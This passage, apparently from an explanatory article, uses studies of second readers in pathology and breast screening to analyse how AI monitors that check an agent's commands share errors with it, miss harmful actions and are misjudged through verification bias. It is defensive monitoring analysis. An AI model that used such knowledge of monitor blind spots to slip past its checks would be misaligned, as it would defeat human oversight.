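|---|---|---|
| Benign or mildly abnormal mole | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9% | 26.0% |
| All lesions | 47.9% | 44.8% |

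Second opinions reduced the share of lesions that received too severe a diagnosis from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. But the much larger share that received too mild a diagnosis stayed at about 42 percent. A majority vote removes mistakes that only a minority of readers make. If three readers each have a 60 percent chance of misjudging a lesion, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will misjudge it 65 percent of the time.

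The choice of second reader made more difference. General pathologists working alone misclassified 52.8 percent of lesions. The figure fell to 50.1 percent when other general pathologists served as second and third readers, and to 40.7 percent when specialists in skin pathology did. But a specialist working alone misclassified 40.5 percent, so replacing the general pathologist with one specialist worked as well as adding two. When specialists filled all three roles, the figure fell to 36.7 percent.

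Some laboratories require a second opinion only when the first pathologist has diagnosed something serious. When the researchers applied this rule to invasive melanoma, overly severe diagnoses fell from 6.3 to 3.8 percent, but overly mild ones rose from 41.6 to 44.7 percent, and overall accuracy did not improve. The second readers could downgrade a correct melanoma diagnosis but never saw the melanomas that the first reader had missed. An organisation that reviews only its monitor's flags likewise never sees what the monitor missed. Letting the first pathologist decide when to get a second opinion worked better. Pathologists wanted one in 43 percent of cases, and getting one in those cases reduced misclassification to 45.5 percent, almost as low as with second opinions on every case.

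The study also shows that agreement can improve faster than accuracy. Two pathologists reading alone gave the same diagnosis 54.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Two diagnoses that both included second opinions matched 64.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Agreement rose by almost ten percentage points, while misclassification fell by only three. A laboratory that judged its second-opinion policy by agreement alone would greatly overestimate the benefit.

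Second opinions can help more when the question is narrower. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a Chinese study of breast cancer laboratories, found that second opinions raised agreement with the reference scores from 80.9 to 90.9 percent. The readers were scoring how much of a tissue sample had taken up a stain for certain proteins. This takes less personal judgement than telling an abnormal mole from a melanoma, which may explain the larger gain.

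### When readers see an AI's answer first

The pathologists in the skin study worked separately, so none could copy another's mistake. Readers who use the same AI program all see the same wrong answers and can copy them.

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), eleven pathologists distinguished between two types of liver cancer on 80 slides, once with an AI model's prediction and once without. Their average accuracy was 89.8 percent without the model and 91.4 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the model's effect depended heavily on whether its prediction was correct. On the hardest tumours, the pathologists were right 76 percent of the time unaided, 95 percent when they saw a correct prediction and 31 percent when they saw a wrong one.

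The drop from 76 to 31 percent probably exaggerates the harm, because tumours that a model gets wrong may also be harder than average for people. But when the researchers compared assisted and unassisted readings of the slides that the model got wrong, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about a quarter as high in the assisted readings.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, looked more closely at the mistakes. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals read 115 larynx biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The program gave a diagnosis and a confidence score. The pathologists found 88.8 percent of invasive cancers with the program and 82.7 percent without it, and the average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with its help.

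The program and the pathologist both missed the cancer in 19 of the 312 assisted readings of cancer slides. These 19 readings involved six slides, and the program had given all six a low confidence score. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without AI. Specialists who missed the cancer still tended to choose a serious precancerous diagnosis, while a recently certified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted the program's predictions that the tissue was normal or only slightly abnormal.

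Five readings are too few to show that young pathologists in general rely too much on AI, and AI assistance helped the group overall. But these readings illustrate how automation bias can make several people's mistakes less independent. If eight readers accept the same wrong prediction, their agreement rises and none of them disputes the error.

### What shared errors cost

A second read adds information only where its errors differ from those of the first. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how far they overlap. It is 0 if one reader's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always make the same mistakes. When two readers each err with probability e on a certain type of case, the probability that both err is

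e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

For the two monitors above, e is 10 percent on harmful actions and 1 percent on harmless ones. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that both miss, out of 20 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Harmless actions that both flag, out of 9,980 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Probability of harm if both flag | 94% | 25% | 15% |

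A flag from one monitor means a 15 percent probability of harm. If a second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, a flag from it too raises this to 94 percent, which would justify blocking almost any action. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second flag raises it only to 25 percent, and the second monitor also catches fewer of the harmful actions that the first one missed than it would if the errors were independent.

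If only one of the two monitors flags an action, the probability of harm is about 1.8 percent, whether ρ is 0 or 0.5. This is because the correlation reduces correct and false lone flags by the same proportion, as long as it is equally strong for missed harms and false alarms. Shared errors therefore make disagreements rarer, but they mainly weaken the evidence from agreement.

For a larger panel, statisticians often convert the number of readers, n, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

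n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When the correlation ρ between readers' errors is 0.5, two readers are worth 1.33 independent ones and ten are worth 1.82. No panel can be worth more than 1/ρ independent readers, which here is 2.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Many companies use one language model to judge the output of another, and some have several models vote. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. One dataset covered 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they picked the same wrong option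 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, without an answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have chosen that answer itself. As a result, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

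In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of model similarity with the same form as kappa. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are.

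Goel and colleagues had nine judges score 39 models and found that the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen2.5 judge rated a small Qwen2.5 model 71 percent correct and a Llama 3.1 model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model only 41 percent. Every judge still favored similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

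Correlated errors make voting by several models less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The models' average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The actual panel was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as its best member.

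All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of the errors on those pairs, the model reported a contradiction where people had not. When all nine models gave the same verdict, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, since they could not add information that none of the models had.

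Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8 percent of the time would both be wrong in 0.64 percent of cases. Pairs of these models were both wrong 7.7 times as often, in about 5 percent of cases. By the formula above, the three models' votes contained as much independent evidence as the votes of 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn against using that number to predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

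A different type of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models that score text against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not determine why. The models may have had similar training or read the criteria too literally, but the human raters had disagreed with each other on some items.

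These experiments used exam questions, sentences and written answers, so their correlations may not apply directly to an agent's commands. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to that setting in *Self-Attribution Bias*, which tested models on coding tasks and actions that agents take through software tools. A model was more likely to overlook a risky action in its own previous turn than the same action in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. Simply telling the model that the action was its own did not have this effect. A company that uses the same model as agent and monitor should therefore start a new conversation for each check. If the monitor must judge its own actions in the original conversation, the company should test it that way, because tests on ready-made examples can make it look more reliable than it is.

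### A stronger related monitor or a weaker unrelated one

A company can look for a monitor that has little in common with its agent, but such a monitor may be a weaker model. If the agent and a related monitor each misjudge 5 percent of commands, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the monitor will miss a fraction 0.05 + 0.95ρ of the agent's mistakes. That is 24 percent when ρ is 0.2 and 43 percent when ρ is 0.4.

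Suppose an unrelated but weaker monitor misjudges 30 percent of commands, independently of the agent. It misses 30 percent of the agent's mistakes and wrongly flags 30 percent of the commands that the agent got right. The related monitor catches more of the mistakes as long as the correlation is below about 0.26. With a correlation of 0.2, it wrongly flags only 4 percent of the commands that the agent got right.

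In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a more independent panel of models was less accurate on a general test but more accurate on comparisons about safety. On the general test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was right 91.5 percent of the time, even though it was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and the three-model panel to only 1.4. On the safety comparisons, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time and the three-model panel 68 percent. Independence was more useful where strong models had less of an advantage, which may be the case for hard safety judgements.

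Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In the general test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three models from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. Similarly, in the skin pathology results, one specialist was better than two more general pathologists.

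A company can run each candidate monitor on harmful actions that its own agent has actually proposed. Sensitivity measured on those actions already reflects any errors the monitor shares with the agent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements worth including in such a test: a model checking its own work, another model in its family, or a model from a different family. The harmless actions in the test should also come from the company's own work, so that it can compare the monitors' false alarms.

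Another option is to give the second check different evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method for panels of models that check factual claims without consulting sources. When the panel accepts a claim but the risk of a shared mistake is high, the method sends the claim to be checked against evidence. For the command that deletes `customers_copy`, the equivalent would be a simple program that looks up whether any live service has read from the table in the past week. The program can also fail, but it is unlikely to do so by misreading the developer's request in the same way as the agent.

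### Mistakes and ambiguous cases

When two readers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the case may not have a clear answer. Two slides from the study by Elmore and colleagues show the difference. On one, 28 of 29 pathologists diagnosed invasive cancer, as the panel had, and the other, who had probably overlooked something, diagnosed DCIS. On the second, which the panel called atypia, 13 of 27 pathologists agreed, 9 chose a benign diagnosis and 5 chose DCIS, so one more opinion would not settle much.

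Mistakes usually concern something a person can check. *Pathology re-review as an essential component of breast cancer management* (Kleer, 2010) discusses a Canadian hospital where a second review changed the diagnosis in 10 of 93 breast cancer cases enough to matter for treatment. The most serious discrepancies in that study included differences in the measured size of a tumour, which someone can measure again.

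People can see the same facts in an ambiguous case and still classify it differently. In *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, Ma, Semsarian and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on how consistently pathologists distinguish low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) from other conditions, and found moderate agreement at best. They also found some evidence that women with low-risk DCIS do about as well without surgery as with it, although all the individual studies had a high risk of bias. They concluded that there was a case for moving the diagnostic threshold or dropping the word "cancer". If experts are still debating what the category should include, a pathologist who disagrees with a colleague about a borderline slide has not necessarily misread it.

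Discussion can be more useful than another vote in such cases. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish specialists separately reviewed slides from ten breast biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. They then met twice online to discuss the cases and the features they had disagreed about.

A reviewer who receives an AI monitor's flag can start with the facts that only the agent or only the monitor had. Suppose the agent had found a note in the project files saying that `customers_copy` was generated for testing, and the monitor had not seen it. The flag was a mistake if the developer confirms that the note is right, but the agent was wrong if the developer opens the table and finds live orders.

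The table might instead hold real customer records that someone copied last year for testing. The agent and the monitor could both know this and still disagree about whether "clean up the test data" covers the table. Asking a third model would only produce another guess about what the developer meant. The developer can say what they meant, and the organisation can write a rule for similar tables in future.

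The organisation should also record ambiguous cases separately from mistakes. If it counts a flag on an ambiguous case as a false alarm whenever a reviewer sets it aside, the monitor's measured PPV will fall, and the organisation may stop showing flags that correctly identified an unclear instruction.

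## What happens when human and AI readers disagree about a mammogram

Breast screening programmes deal with disagreements between two readers every day. They also learn of some of their mistakes, because a cancer that both readers missed may grow until the woman or her doctor notices it. Researchers have tried adding an AI reader to this routine in four places, so there is a good deal of evidence about how radiologists respond to its flags.

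### Double reading and arbitration

In *independent double reading*, two radiologists read the same mammogram without seeing each other's opinion. In Norway, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the woman gets a normal result and comes back in two years. If either gives a 2 or higher, the two discuss the images and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. They then *recall* the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding.

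Screening programmes settle disagreements between readers by *arbitration*, which they organise differently. In Norway and Germany, the original readers take part in the discussion. In the Australian service described in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a highly experienced third reader decides. Most British services either arbitrate only when the readers disagree or arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers want it.

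Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues analysed the results for 487,118 Norwegian women (*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 2022). The table covers the women whose images went to discussion.

| Suspicious score from | Women | Recalled | Cancers found in those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 10,970 (77%) | 2,327 (21%) |
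| One radiologist | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 (8%) |

Only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious of 697 of the 3,024 cancers, or 23 percent. A single reader would have missed about half of those on average, so the second reader raised detection by roughly 13 percent. That is within the range of 6 to 15 percent that Robinson and Johnston (2024) give in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*. At their unit in Northern Ireland, panels recalled 38 percent of the women on whom the readers had disagreed, compared with 25 percent in Norway.

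The Norwegian panels dismissed 27,008 cases in which one radiologist had been suspicious. Within two years, 340 of these women (1.3 percent) were diagnosed with breast cancer. Some of these were *interval cancers*, which are found between a negative screening and the next one. After adjusting for age and for whether it was a woman's first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women whose case the panel had dismissed as for women whom both radiologists had passed, so a dismissed flag still carried some information. But 735 of the 911 interval cancers were in women whom both radiologists had passed, and whose cases no panel had discussed.

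Interval cancers can be used to check a reader's decision later, but not every one is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Those tumours may have grown later or been invisible on an X-ray. Interval cancers also don't capture every mistake, since a slow-growing cancer that readers missed may not be found until the next screening or later. Researchers should therefore compare interval cancers under two reading arrangements rather than count each one as an error.

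### AI in place of the second reader

The most detailed evidence on arbitration comes from two London screening centres. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 45,602 women screened years earlier and processed each case in two ways. In the human arm, they used the opinions two readers had given at the time. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second with that of Google's mammography system.

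The researchers then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases again under each centre's usual rule. In the AI arm, each pair looked at the new and any previous mammograms before seeing the first reader's opinion and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The pairs knew which opinion came from a person, which may have affected their decisions.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human reads, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised the number of arbitrations by 53 percent, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22 percent at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues put the saving in reading time at 40 percent, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, but on that assumption the counts above give about a third. The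 AI could not handle 8.7 percent of the original cases, such as those of women with implants, and these would still need two human readers.

The next table shows how many cancers each arm would have caught if every suspicious reading had led to a recall, and how many it caught after arbitration. The researchers followed up for 39 months, so they could include cancers that nobody had found at the original screening.

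| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity (44,879 women without cancer) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

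The final results of the two arms were almost the same. Warren and colleagues tested whether the AI arm was *noninferior*, meaning no more than five percentage points worse in sensitivity or specificity, and it passed easily. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged more than twice as many interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round as the human arm, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

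Panels in the human arm dismissed cancers too, including 26 of the 352 that the centres had found at the time, so a new pair of readers can reach a different decision from the original panel on the same images. They also dismissed 59 percent of the interval and next-round cancers that either human reader had noticed, compared with 75 percent in the AI arm.

Arbitration also prevented about 3,900 false recalls in the AI arm but lost 117 cancers, or about 33 false recalls avoided per cancer lost. In the human arm, the ratio was about 42 to one. By the cost rule for blocking, arbitration in the AI arm did more good than harm if losing a cancer at this stage was less than about 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. People can reasonably disagree about that, especially since recalls might not have found all the lost cancers.

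### The correct flags that the panels overruled

The AI had correctly flagged 93 of the women with cancer whom the panels did not recall. For 84 of them, the researchers knew where the cancer was and could compare its position with the AI's boxes.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of two or more cancers | 4 |
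| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 women for whom the AI had marked only the wrong place, the panel may have judged the marked area correctly. The flag counted as correct only because the woman had cancer somewhere else. This happened often with interval cancers, which human readers had missed. The AI flagged 27 percent of the women with these cancers but marked the right place in only 16 percent. Something similar could happen if an AI monitor flagged the right session but the wrong command. A reviewer who examined that command would have good reason to overrule the flag, even though a test that scored only whole sessions would count it as a success.

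That still leaves 48 women in whom the AI had marked a real cancer. Some of the flags were hard to use. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 wrongly placed boxes each, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. The software did not display the score it calculated for each box, so a low-scoring box looked the same as a high-scoring one. In three quarters of the overruled cases, the panel could also compare the new mammograms with previous ones, which the AI could not do, and an area that had not changed in three years may well have looked harmless.

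The panels correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 flags on healthy women, or 74 percent. But they overruled a similar share of its flags on difficult cancers. The AI's sensitivity implies that it flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the panels overruled 80 of those flags, or roughly three in four. On these cases, the panels were hardly better than chance at telling the AI's correct flags from its false ones.

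More experience with AI might help. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI for mammography before, and at the end most said they "somewhat trusted" it. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, including previous images in the AI's analysis and telling readers afterwards which of its predictions were correct. They did not test any of these changes. The readers knew their decisions would not affect any patient, and several of the researchers worked for Google.

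These results suggest that simulations can mislead when they leave out the panel's reaction. In a companion study of the same AI system, Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the AI and found that detection rose by 17.7 percent. When real people arbitrated, Warren and colleagues measured 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, which was not a statistically significant difference.

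### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and if any of them flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. The radiologists did not see the AI's result until that discussion. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results of a follow-up analysis from 2025. The last column below is the product of the other two.

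| Flagged by | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panels recalled a woman about three times as often when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was over six times as common in those flagged only by the AI as in those flagged by one radiologist. The researchers suggest that panels relied less on the AI than on a colleague, though the radiologists may have had good reason to distrust it.

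The higher PPV for women flagged only by the AI doesn't prove that its flags are more accurate than a radiologist's, because it may reflect a stricter standard for recall. Suppose the panel recalled women flagged only by the AI when it judged their risk to be above 10 percent, and women flagged by one radiologist when it judged their risk to be above 2 percent. The first group would contain only the clearest cases and so have a higher PPV, even if the AI's flags were no more accurate overall.

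The figures are also consistent with the panel using a single standard. It could have recalled every woman whose risk of cancer was above 2 percent, whether the AI or a radiologist flagged her. Of 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, 46 might have had a risk of 22 percent and the rest 1 percent. Of 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist, 142 might have had a risk of 3.4 percent and the rest 1 percent. The panel's decisions would then produce exactly the first two rows of the table.

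Statisticians call this difficulty *infra-marginality*. The average result among those selected does not reveal the standard applied to borderline cases. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, describe a bank whose minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers. The bank may be demanding more of minority applicants, but repayment rates can also differ under a single standard if risk is distributed differently within the two groups. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that comparing average outcomes between groups could be misleading.

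The Swedish analysis also mentions a more innocent explanation for the low recall rate, which is that the cancers only the AI flags may be harder for a radiologist to see. In programmes where the original readers sit on the panel, radiologists can also explain their own flags, whereas the AI's flag is only a mark on an image.

The table contains a stronger hint that panels gave the AI too little weight. Panels recalled 57 percent of the women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI, and only 2.5 percent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled women flagged by the AI and one radiologist less often, although cancer was ten times as common among those recalled. Differences in how risk was spread within the two groups could also explain this, but they would have to be very large. One possible reason for the gap in cancer rates is that the two radiologists were making the same mistakes,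 so their agreement added little.

### How much a panel's standard matters

Panels in a German study recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used a different program, Transpara, alongside two radiologists for 15,356 women. Cases that Transpara gave its highest score, 10, went to the consensus conference.

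| | Two radiologists | With the AI as third reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

In Germany, the AI alone sent 861 more cases to the conference, which recalled 149 of the women and found 10 cancers. That was 17 percent of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 4.6 percent in Sweden, but only 7 percent of those recalled had cancer, compared with 22 percent in Sweden. The number of cancers found per 1,000 such flags was almost the same, at 12 in Germany and 10 in Sweden. The programs and their thresholds differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results are consistent with the German conferences having recalled more women with less suspicious mammograms and found few additional cancers among them.

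The type of cancer matters too. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged belonged to a group that usually grows slowly, and finding more of these raises concern about *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI scored below 10, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The researchers estimated that replacing one radiologist with the AI would have meant missing four or five cancers that the three readers together found.

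No simple rule shows which reader to believe. In the German study, the AI caught more of the small tumours than the average radiologist did. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern with the program from the Swedish trial. It examined 26 cancers on which the AI and at least one human reader had disagreed. The cancers the AI had missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, while those a person had missed had a median size of 21 millimetres. The 14 radiologists who looked at the 26 cases agreed poorly about what they saw, so an arbitrator's decision on such a case may depend heavily on who the arbitrator is.

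### Verification bias

When a panel overrules a flag, the woman usually has no further tests. If she has cancer, it is found only when it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. If the panel recalls her, further tests show within weeks whether the flag was right. *Verification bias* is the distortion that occurs when the decision being studied determines which cases get the reference test.

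The bias makes panels look better than they are. Of 1,000 women flagged only by the AI in the Swedish trial, the panel recalled 46, found 10 cancers and sent the other 954 home. Suppose that 1.3 percent of those 954 had a cancer that surfaced within two years, the same share as among women whom Norwegian panels dismissed after one radiologist flagged them. That would be 12 more cancers, and the panel would have overruled more than half of the AI's correct flags. But at the end of the screening round, its records would show only the 10 correct flags it had upheld.

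The German study has the same problem. It reports a sensitivity of 100 percent for the three readers combined because it could count only cancers in women whom at least one reader had flagged and the panel had then recalled. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow the women long enough to count interval cancers, and may therefore have understated what the AI can add.

One way to count a panel's mistakes is to wait and see which women develop cancer. Warren and colleagues could count them without waiting because they used old mammograms and already knew what had happened to the women. According to AuntMinnie, the Swedish researchers planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed. If women dismissed after an AI flag turn out to have many more cancers than women dismissed after a radiologist's flag, that would be much better evidence than the PPVs that the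 panels unduly distrusted the AI.

Follow-up still leaves some uncertainty about whether the AI detected the cancer or was right by chance. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviews 46 interval cancers, 17 of which had received the AI's highest score. In 4 of those 17, radiologists found no sign of cancer on the earlier images, even though they knew where it had appeared. The AI may have detected something too subtle for people to see, or it may have responded to something else.

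A second remedy is to give some doubtful cases a better test straight away. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, women could have an MRI scan if radiologists had passed their mammograms but an AI program rated them as high-risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common in women who had the scan as in those who did not. MRI is too expensive to give everyone, but the AI's score can help decide who should have it.

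Companies that run AI monitors face the same bias and have fewer ways of correcting it. If a developer overrules a flag and the command deletes a table that nobody opens for six months, the log will record the flag as a false alarm. The company can investigate a random sample of overruled flags as thoroughly as it would an incident. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose the flags themselves will tend to pick the ones that already seemed doubtful.

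### An alert after the radiologist has called the case normal

A program can also withhold its flag until a radiologist has made a decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion. No alert appeared if the radiologist was already suspicious.

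Among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI, the numbers were as follows.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after almost half of the alerts, and at least 9 percent of the alerts were for women with cancer, compared with roughly 1 percent of the flags that only the AI raised in the third-reader studies. The threshold was probably one reason, because the alert appeared for fewer than 1 percent of women, while Transpara alone sent about 6 percent to the German conference. The alert could also appear after only one radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, so some of the cancers may have been easier to see.

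For that reason, not all of the 204 cancers are additional. The other radiologist would have flagged some of them anyway, and the study does not report how many. It also does not report how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer, so verification bias may affect its figures on alerts too.

Eisemann and colleagues compared mammograms read with AI to mammograms read without it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent, with slightly fewer recalls. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8 percent. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they used it more for women at low risk. The AI tagged 59 percent of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53 percent in the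 control group.

The researchers adjusted for the AI's own prediction and for the pair of radiologists, and a check with a placebo intervention found no sign of remaining bias. Even so, the alerts can't account for the whole estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000 women. Cancers found after accepted alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000, and another reader would have found some of those anyway. The rest could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 1.7. It could also come from the extra attention that radiologists were free to give to other cases, or from a difference between the groups that the adjustment missed. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

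The other part of the system tagged examinations as normal, and radiologists saw this tag before they read the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither the tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they still sent 8,032 of the tagged cases to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. The women with cancer benefited because a radiologist did not simply accept the tag. It is harder to tell from ordinary screening whether other radiologists missed cancers because they accepted it, and researchers have studied that question with deliberately wrong AI advice.

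### AI that decides how many people read

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram first, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading and followed them for two years.

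Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for those screened without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The trial counted later cancers in both groups whether or not anyone had flagged them, so it largely avoids the verification bias of the third-reader studies.

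The trial found 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the headline that AI "cuts" them by that much goes too far. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with a reduction of about a third or an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to at least 20 percent more interval cancers, and it showed that this was unlikely. That is valuable because the radiologists did 44 percent less reading, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*.

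Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent with AI, but sensitivity can rise even when screening misses just as many cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening with AI found 338 cancers and missed 82 that appeared before the next screening, known as interval cancers. Screening without AI found 262 and missed 93. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Even if none of the 76 would have surfaced in that time and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, measured sensitivity would have risen to 78 percent.

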